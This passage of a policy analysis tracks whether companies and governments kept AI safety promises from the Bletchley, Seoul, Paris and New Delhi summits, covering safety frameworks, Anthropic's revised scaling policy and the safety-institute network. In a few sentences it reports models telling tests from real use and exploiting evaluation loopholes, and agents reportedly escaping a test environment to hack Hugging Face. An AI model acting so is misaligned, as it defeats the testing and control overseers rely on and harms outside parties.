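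The ITU, a UN agency, later reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that, according to the tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. The ITU did not name the last six, but they are probably the six original signatories without a framework in the table above.

These counts give at least three defensible answers to the question of how well the companies did.

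| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only full compliance | 6 ÷ 16 | 37.5% |
| Give half credit for partial compliance | (6 + 2) ÷ 16 | 50% |
| Count partial and full compliance alike | (6 + 4) ÷ 16 | 62.5% |

According to the tracker, ten of the sixteen companies did at least part of what they had promised, and ten left at least part of it undone. The two groups overlap because some companies kept only part of their promises. A minister could therefore accurately cite the first figure to present Seoul as a success, and a campaigner could just as accurately cite the second to present it as a failure.

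The parties to the Seoul commitments had never chosen a scorer, agreed on a scoring rule or defined partial compliance, so the Midas Project had to decide for itself, and some cases were close. METR's early list marked xAI's framework as a draft. Another reviewer might have given Samsung some credit for its on-device framework, or IBM some for its summary. With only sixteen companies, moving one from "fallen short" to "fully met" changes the share rated "fully met" by more than six percentage points.

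An official scorer would have faced the same borderline cases, but the companies would have known the rules before they wrote their frameworks, and anyone who disagreed with the result could have disputed a single published decision. No government had arranged for anyone to do the scoring. The most widely cited score for a promise made to two governments came from a small watchdog, which did useful work but had set its own standard.

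### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish on time and still leave out things it promised to include. METR's December 2025 comparison goes through the elements of the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. All except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Leaving these out isn't automatically a breach, because companies can define their thresholds in other ways under the Seoul text, for instance by an estimate of the risk.

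Clause IV, the most demanding promise in the text, commits companies not to develop or deploy a model they can't make safe enough. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By METR's count, six of the twenty signatories had published policies with both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

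In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the frameworks' quality. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. These covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

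Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down against criteria from a scheme that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. Those industries have managed serious risks for decades, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. Staff may also do better or worse than their company's documents suggest.

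Some of the detailed findings, however, bear directly on the Seoul text, especially on whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was not clear who would have the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

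Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. This may be their most serious finding, because the Seoul text requires companies to explain such changes publicly. Without a log of changes and reasons, a reader can't tell whether a company has learned something about a risk or just lowered its standards.

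Establishing whether companies follow their frameworks is harder still. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says compliance is often unclear and argues for outside checks. When it appeared in May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The Seoul text did not require the other companies to do the same.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

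The Seoul companies had also promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to be open about how they assess the risks. In 2025, this promise led to a public dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. In its first explanation, on 2 April, Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the production version was ready. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all its free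 users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific results. The document reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

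On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They objected to the sparse first model card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

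Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers rigorously check its models. It told TIME that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included the UK institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, the UK institute received the model only after its release.

The Seoul text supports Google on some of these points. The signatories set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so a full report that arrived nearly five weeks late is hard to call a breach of the wording, even if the delay defeats much of the purpose. They also had not promised to give any government a model before release. Google's position is weaker on the commitment to explain how outside bodies take part in assessing risks, which applies even if a company involves none. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions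 about testing by the British and American institutes. It first disclosed the British institute's role in August, when TIME was preparing its report on the letter.

The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and the test dates. Each request would fill a gap in the Seoul text. But the 60 signatories were acting as individual members of Parliament, with no power to amend the commitments or to rule on whether Google had broken them.

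Other companies' reporting was no better. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July but had published no safety report for it at the time of the letter. PauseAI told TIME it had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

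OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so this argument may well be sound. But if a company decides for itself which of its models are at the frontier, it can also decide which ones it has to report on.

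### Anthropic's revision of its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, received the highest marks from both the Midas Project and Stelling and colleagues. On 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed, the company replaced it with a third version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet.

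Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls, according to the news site Firstpost. The 2026 version has no such requirement. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what other companies do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the latter that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has also added some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

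Anthropic's main reason for dropping its safety pledge is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

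Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change, including that its thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

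Anthropic also blamed governments for acting slowly on AI safety and said its own future requirements would be hard to meet alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which wrote that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it argued that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

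In place of the pledge, Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. It will also set public safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, though it does not regard these goals as hard commitments. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. That is a harsh reading. The public could learn more about Anthropic's models from regular risk reports than it did from the old policy, although the reports would not stop the company from training a model.

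Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for companies with careless competitors. However, the signatories also agreed that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve if they published their reasons (ETO has the full text), and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The wording favours Anthropic because clause IV is one of the paragraphs the signatories allowed themselves to revise, although one could object that a company may change how it keeps risks down but may not drop the promise to stop. If clause IV can be revised in this way, any signatory could withdraw the strongest promise in the summit series on its own, provided it explained why in public.

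Anthropic's argument about competitors would also be weaker if it could have relied on them to stop. Fifteen other companies made the same promise at Seoul on the same day, which should have reassured each company that the others would keep it. But by the end of 2025, only five companies besides Anthropic had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment, and nobody was checking whether the companies would act on those conditions.

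Anthropic lists further versions of the policy that took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. The grades from 2025 therefore apply to a version that is no longer in force.

### Where the law now requires a framework

Some of the commitments companies made voluntarily at Seoul have since become legal requirements. In its post, Anthropic cited the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples.

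The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For example, one measure quoted by METR requires signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is stricter than the Seoul text and addresses the vague thresholds that both the Midas Project and Stelling and colleagues complained about.

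In California, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because of the words "comply with", a company can break the law by ignoring its own policy. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but noted that it remains legally unclear what would count as one. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

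These laws add several things the Seoul commitments lacked, including an official body in Europe to receive the frameworks and a penalty in California. But each company still writes its own framework, and a framework that promises very little is easy to comply with. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Seoul signatories that fall outside these laws still have only their voluntary commitments from 2024.

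The legal duties limit the effect of changes like Anthropic's. The company addresses those duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting its voluntary policy does not release it from them.

### The New Delhi pledges

None of this evidence shows whether companies are keeping the two pledges they made in New Delhi in February 2026. The Midas Project, METR and SaferAI all did the work described here before that summit, and their criteria concern frameworks for severe risks. To assess the New Delhi pledges as the Midas Project assessed the Seoul commitments, a reviewer would need to know which companies signed, what each must produce, and by when.

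## Which promises by governments lapsed, and which were carried forward?

Governments are harder to grade than companies because they promised many different things, mostly without deadlines, while the companies that signed at Seoul all had to produce a similar document by the same date. The practical method is to trace each government promise from its first text to the latest public sign of activity.

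A promise has lapsed if its deadline has passed or later summits have dropped it, and nobody has said publicly whether the signatories kept it. Officials may still have done the work in private. A promise with no deadline can remain in place for years without anyone doing much about it.

### Shared risk thresholds

The clearest lapse was on shared risk thresholds. At Seoul, ministers hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. The press expected more. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that more than two dozen countries had committed to developing shared thresholds.

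A few months later, governments still had not agreed on thresholds. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, said governments had to settle them before a network of safety institutes could do much to improve safety. It was hopeful that the companies' promise to set their own thresholds could lead to a "globally harmonized approach". *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*, from CFG, a European think tank, quoted the Seoul ministers on thresholds and complained that many urgent problems lacked coordination despite general agreement that they mattered.

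The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and the deadline passed. The leaders' statement did not mention thresholds. Officials may have exchanged unpublished drafts, but the promise had lapsed under the definition above.

Researchers kept working on the question. In August 2025 an Oxford research group published *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which combined a survey of experts with a public consultation. It covered several kinds of limit, including limits on the computing power used to train a model and on what the model can do, as well as "red lines". Ministers at Seoul had planned to involve researchers in this sort of work, but the survey appeared six months after the deadline and was not a proposal from the 27 governments.

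Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, still has no risk thresholds of its own. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The MPs wanted the government to decide what risks society should accept, with Parliament holding it to account. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds, rather than the harmonised approach Brookings had hoped for, and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

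By then the idea had returned outside the summit series. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They urged UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Call does not specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) says governments would have to negotiate them, along with everything else about the institution.

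In one respect, the Call has weaker support than the Seoul statement. The US, Britain and France all signed at Seoul, but Hindustan Times found none of them among the Call's 22 signatories. China, which did not sign the Seoul statement, is also missing. Of the ten countries whose leaders signed the separate Seoul Declaration, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore appear in Asianet Newsable's list of endorsers. The Call revives the subject of thresholds, but without the support of most of the governments that host the leading developers, and it does not take up the unfinished work from Seoul.

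### Testing models before release

Promises about government testing have a better record. The governments at the Bletchley testing session planned to build up their own capability and share results.

Governments made quick progress in building the capacity to evaluate AI models. By the autumn of 2024, the UK, the US, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had all set up safety institutes, according to Brookings. The British institute had released Inspect, an open-source platform for evaluating models, and the American one had signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain had promised at Bletchley to have its evaluation process ready for the models of 2024, and it seems to have done so, though Brookings says only that the institute "appears" to have developed its capacity fairly rapidly.

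The American institute has since changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still works on tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explained that the questions cover information with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

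A government needs access to a model before it can assess it with a test like DualChem. Britain chaired the Bletchley session on testing, but three years later it still had no right to test a model, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the safety institute, relied on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that this arrangement did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs called for legal powers of access and for a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release. Their finding applies only to Britain.

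Governments have not broken a promise here, because they never promised to secure access, nor did the companies promise to give it. The Bletchley text already had this gap.

Early access to models may also be less useful than it was in 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability even when they see a model before its release.

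The sharing of test results is much harder to trace, because governments might well keep such exchanges confidential. Evaluators are also still debating what to share. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described a recent paper in which the Canadian safety institute argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods. The institute would still withhold some details, such as data on chemical or biological hazards and techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

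Some governments now cooperate in pairs. In October 2026, Britain and Canada, which both attended the Bletchley session, renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. They agreed to hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is a modest commitment for two close allies three years after Bletchley. They also planned to collaborate on interoperable security standards. Participants at Bletchley had planned secondments and shared standards too, so this part of the agenda has been carried forward.

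The leaders who endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian Call asked companies to introduce "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call itself does not oblige companies to do so.

### How severe risks faded from the declarations

At Bletchley, 28 countries accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul, ministers went further by describing what a dangerous ability would look like. The Paris statement, nine months later, was largely about other subjects.

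Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the change in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. He says he was among the AI safety researchers who expected France to respect the process begun at Bletchley. He writes that organisations wanting to present company safety frameworks or discuss emerging security threats had to use hotels around Paris instead of the venue, and that the organisers put discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. He also says delegates heard from the opening address that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, was science fiction.

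The published statement supports his main point, since it commends the earlier summits for their progress on safety but sets no new task on severe risks. He was disappointed, though, and someone who cared more about investment or access would probably describe the summit as livelier.

Political pressure was behind this. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the US had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If that report was right, the French met at most one of the three conditions, because the final statement discusses both energy use and the UN. The US did not sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The British government had almost the opposite objection, complaining that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national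 security".

"Secure and trusted AI" was one of seven pillars at the New Delhi summit, where India hosted and the declaration was broad. But India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, endorsed a narrower scientific report on frontier risks, the 2026 Safety Report. In a foreword, he drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. He also wrote that the world's frameworks for managing risk were "still immature", and that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

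This fading is hard to call a broken promise, because the Bletchley signatories had resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks but hadn't promised to mention those risks in every later text. Some people who worry about severe risks didn't want them back on the summit agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that steering the Indian summit towards Bletchley's goals "would be a mistake", because it would muddle issues better handled separately and produce watered-down texts. He preferred dedicated talks among the countries with the most advanced AI, partly because the US would find a narrower agenda easier to accept.

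Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected that a major security incident might revive interest, and this may have happened in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the leaders behind the September Call pointed to recent cases of AI systems going rogue. The newspaper gave the example of OpenAI's agents, which escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

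Britain, which began the summit series, also made the most recent proposal. Around the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) listed his four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and benefits for the public. AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for G20 members to discuss. The first three safeguards would have fitted the Bletchley agenda, but Burnham chose to pursue them through the G20.

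### The initiatives launched in Paris

The Paris summit produced new organisations as well as a statement. Bello listed three: Current AI, which supports public-interest AI technology; ROOST, a repository of open tools for online safety; and INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI. The statement's signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

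INESIA, the French institute, is the easiest promise to follow. In July 2026 it was a member of the international network of institutes and had published advice for evaluators short of time, computing power or access. It recommends that they first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then begin with quick tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. The summit may not deserve credit for the institute, because Brookings had already counted France among the countries with a safety institute in 2024.

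No later summit text has reported on Current AI or ROOST, but that alone does not mean they lapsed, since neither had a deadline for delivering anything to the other governments. One could assess Current AI by comparing what its backers pledged with what its accounts record as received and what it has paid out. ROOST would need a different test, such as how many platforms use its tools.

The International Energy Agency gave a launch date of 10 April 2025 for its observatory, so an outsider can check whether the agency kept its word by looking for the observatory and its data. The leaders set no date for the observatories on work. An existing labour ministry or research centre could also call itself part of the network without starting anything new, so it is hard to say what would count as a lapse.

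The biggest sums announced at the summit were for investment. According to RUSI's commentary, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI. Private investors, not the French state, would have to spend the first sum. Neither figure is evidence of spending, and adding them together could count some projects twice.

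### The initiatives launched in New Delhi

The New Delhi initiatives are less than a year old, are voluntary for governments and have no deadlines, so it is too early to say they have lapsed. But we can compare what the summit announced with what observers expected of it.

Just before the summit, Bello wrote that it was expected to deliver three main outcomes. The first was an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research facility run by a group of states, like the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The second was a Global South network on AI safety and evaluation, led by the research organisation Digital Futures Lab. The third was more than 200 specialised AI models trained on Indian data and hosted in India, along with a doubling of commitments to Indian AI infrastructure from $70 billion to $140 billion.

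Bello had reported expectations of a research facility and a Global South network, but the three initiatives attached to the declaration were the Charter and the two Commons. The facility and the network may have gone ahead separately. Neither India nor anyone else was obliged to meet these expectations, and the research facility was always the most difficult of them. Bello warned that geopolitical divisions were a real obstacle to sharing data and models fully.

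India's government claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, well above the expected $140 billion. Because the gap is so large, it is important to know what each total counted and whether some of the money would have been spent without a summit.

The Global South network was meant to fill a gap that still exists. Bello observed that the international network of institutes concentrates on the Global North. When that network met in July 2026, it had one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. India was not a member either, although it had set up an AI safety institute in January 2025.

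### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report promised at Bletchley is the governments' most successful commitment, although only an interim version was ready for Seoul. The full report followed in January 2025, about eight months late and a few weeks before the Paris summit. Bengio and his colleagues published a second full report in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

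At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a single report. Bengio presented a second report as building on the same mandate. The organisers appointed advisers for its planning phase from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, so preparations began almost as soon as the first report was out, and the change to a new host with new priorities did not interrupt them.

Bengio and colleagues name fourteen people in the secretariat, nine at AISI in London and five at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The list doesn't show how much of their time they spend on the report. The British state owns the copyright, and enquiries go to the UK's technology department. This suggests that Britain bears much of the cost, though copyright is weak evidence of who pays.

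The secretariat is a small part of the operation. More than 30 people wrote the report under Bengio's direction, with guidance from over 100 experts. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The writers had full discretion over the content, which governments could advise on but not veto. Not needing every country to approve the wording probably made the report easier to finish on time.

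The report has broad but incomplete political support. It lists 29 countries that nominated members of the advisory panel, including China and India, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The US is not listed, although it supported the original plan at Bletchley.

The 2025 edition of the report included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. After consultation, the organisers limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. This brought the report closer to the original concerns of the Bletchley summit while later summits were moving away from them.

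The report also gives a little information on whether companies followed through on their promises. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that most measures for managing risk remain voluntary. They did not set out to check each signatory against the Seoul text.

The report received little prominence at the Paris summit, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, expected it to be showcased in New Delhi. It was still reaching new audiences in September 2026, when speakers presented it at Daystar University in Kenya, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. It is not yet clear whether a third edition will be ready for the Geneva summit.

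### The network of safety institutes

The other promise governments carried forward was the international network on AI safety science, which leaders had proposed at Seoul without setting a date. Bello records that the network first met only six months later, in San Francisco, where members agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and information-sharing.

Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. All but Kenya signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy also signed there but are not members in their own right.

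The US chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the time of the Paris summit, according to RUSI's commentary. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, Britain took over as Network Coordinator and the members dropped "Safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Narayan emphasised public trust and the adoption of AI, while Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, promised to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

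The new name describes much of what the network had already been doing. Its members published two joint exercises in 2025, both led by Britain, Singapore and Japan. In the first, they examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as taking part, all except the US. It is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the deadline for shared thresholds passed.

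The second exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that decide for themselves which steps a task needs and use other software to complete them. Members looked for better ways to test agents in areas including fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

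In both exercises the members were trying to improve testing methods, not certify any model as safe to release. This work is useful groundwork for the pre-release testing discussed at Bletchley, because a government relying on another's results needs to know that both would have measured the same thing. But it is some way from a system in which several governments examine a new model together and publish a verdict.

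The network has kept meeting. After the San Diego meeting, AISI reported growing agreement on the basic principles of evaluation, and members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit. In July 2026 they met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference. By then they had completed their first best-practice guidance, intended for independent evaluators.

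The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. Results can be hard to compare even when two institutes give the same model the same questions. If one allows five attempts at each question and the other allows only one, the first may report a much more capable model, though neither has made a mistake. Agreed settings and scoring rules would remove that difference.

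With this guidance, the members delivered what ministers had planned at Seoul two years earlier, when they said their institutes would collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The ministers had set no deadline, so the guidance was not late. It does not fill the gap on thresholds, because it covers how to measure what a model can do, and governments would still have to decide which results are intolerable.

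The network's members next plan to agree further best practices, particularly for agents. The network has no single staff of its own comparable to the Safety Report's secretariat. Britain coordinates it through AISI, which described the role as one for 2026, so the arrangement may change in 2027.

### Where each promise stood in late 2026

The table gives the last known status of each commitment. "Not determined" means the point is open, not that nothing happened. The Safety Report and the network both had continuing staff, but that may not be why they survived. Government testing also has staff, but they have not secured access to models.

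| Thread | Staff | Funder | Due date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk thresholds (Seoul) | None named | None named | Paris summit, February 2025 | Lapsed; leaders raised the idea again outside the series in September 2026 |
| Government testing before release (Bletchley) | National institutes | National governments | None for access | Testing continues; Britain still relies on voluntary access |
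| Severe risks in summit declarations | Each host's temporary team | Each host | None | Prominent at Bletchley and Seoul, marginal since Paris |
| INESIA (Paris) | The institute's own | Not determined | None | Active in July 2026 |
| Current AI and ROOST (Paris) | Not determined | Not determined | None | Launched in February 2025; later results not determined |
| Energy observatory (Paris) | International Energy Agency | Not determined | 10 April 2025 | Not determined |
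| Observatories on AI and jobs (Paris) | Not determined | Not determined | None | Not determined |
| Charter and two Commons (New Delhi) | Not determined | Not determined | None | Announced in February 2026; later use not determined |
| International AI Safety Report (Bletchley) | Fourteen named people at AISI and Mila | Probably the UK, at least in part | Seoul summit, May 2024 | Carried forward; second full edition in February 2026 |
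| Network of institutes (Seoul) | Members' own, with the UK coordinating | Not determined | None | Carried forward; met and completed guidance in July 2026 |

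## Why do promises lapse, and would a secretariat have saved them?

The promise on risk thresholds is the best lapse to study because it had a deadline and nobody publicly withdrew it. Ministers meeting in Seoul on 22 May 2024 planned to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, which opened 264 days later with no sign of them. The lack of a secretariat could explain this, but so could a change of government in Washington, competition between companies and countries, weak wording, or a host with different priorities.

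### How a promise gets lost between hosts

The Seoul summit produced four separate texts, and nobody compiled a list of what they contained. Even specialists then gave accounts of the promises that didn't match the texts. In January 2025, Dennis, Ben Clifford (not the sherpa Matt Clifford) and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, asked for progress updates in Paris on three initiatives: the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. They knew the summit series well, since they were writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had just co-hosted the San Francisco conference on the frameworks. But they didn't mention the threshold proposals, which were due within weeks. They also wrote that companies at Seoul had agreed to give access to their models for testing before release, a promise that isn't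 in the companies' text.

No single ministry was responsible for drafting the threshold proposals either. Twenty-seven countries and the EU had promised them jointly, so each ministry could assume that another was writing the first draft. The companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks at the San Francisco conference, according to Dennis and colleagues, but the ministers had not arranged a similar checkpoint before their deadline.

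Meanwhile, Sunak and Yoon, who had chaired the Seoul leaders' meeting, both lost power before the deadline their ministers had set. Sunak lost an election in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon that December, which suspended him from office. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025.

France, as the new host, was free to write about other subjects. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduced a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit, which contained nothing about thresholds or plans to develop them. Once a summit text leaves out a promise, the next host has little reason to look for it. An Indian official who prepared for New Delhi by reading the Paris statement would have learned only that earlier summits had launched "voluntary commitments".

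Hosts also tend to get more credit for launching something than for finishing a predecessor's work. After the New Delhi summit, Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* described global AI governance as "fragmented, securitised, and initiative-heavy".

A secretariat could have helped with most of this. Its staff could have kept a list of promises, set a date for a first draft, briefed the new officials and asked the 27 governments to choose a lead country. But they could not have told France what to put in its statement.

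### The Global Network Initiative's diagnosis

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, pointed to the same gap after New Delhi. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, wrote that the series lacks "a comprehensive governing framework, a central secretariat, or a coordinating body". As a result, nobody knows far ahead who the hosts will be. Switzerland's turn was confirmed only at the New Delhi summit, and the UAE's plan to co-host in 2027 and host in 2028 was still unconfirmed when they wrote in April 2026. Groups that want to influence a summit therefore struggle to plan their budgets and work. The lack of coordination also leaves no framework for tracking progress from one summit to the next, so the commitments risk "becoming performative".

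Others made similar complaints. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, a brief written with a law centre in Delhi, called on organisers to evaluate progress on past commitments as well as set new priorities. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found no means of enforcement in the New Delhi outcome. It asked for measurable indicators, but looked to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to supply them rather than to a summit secretariat.

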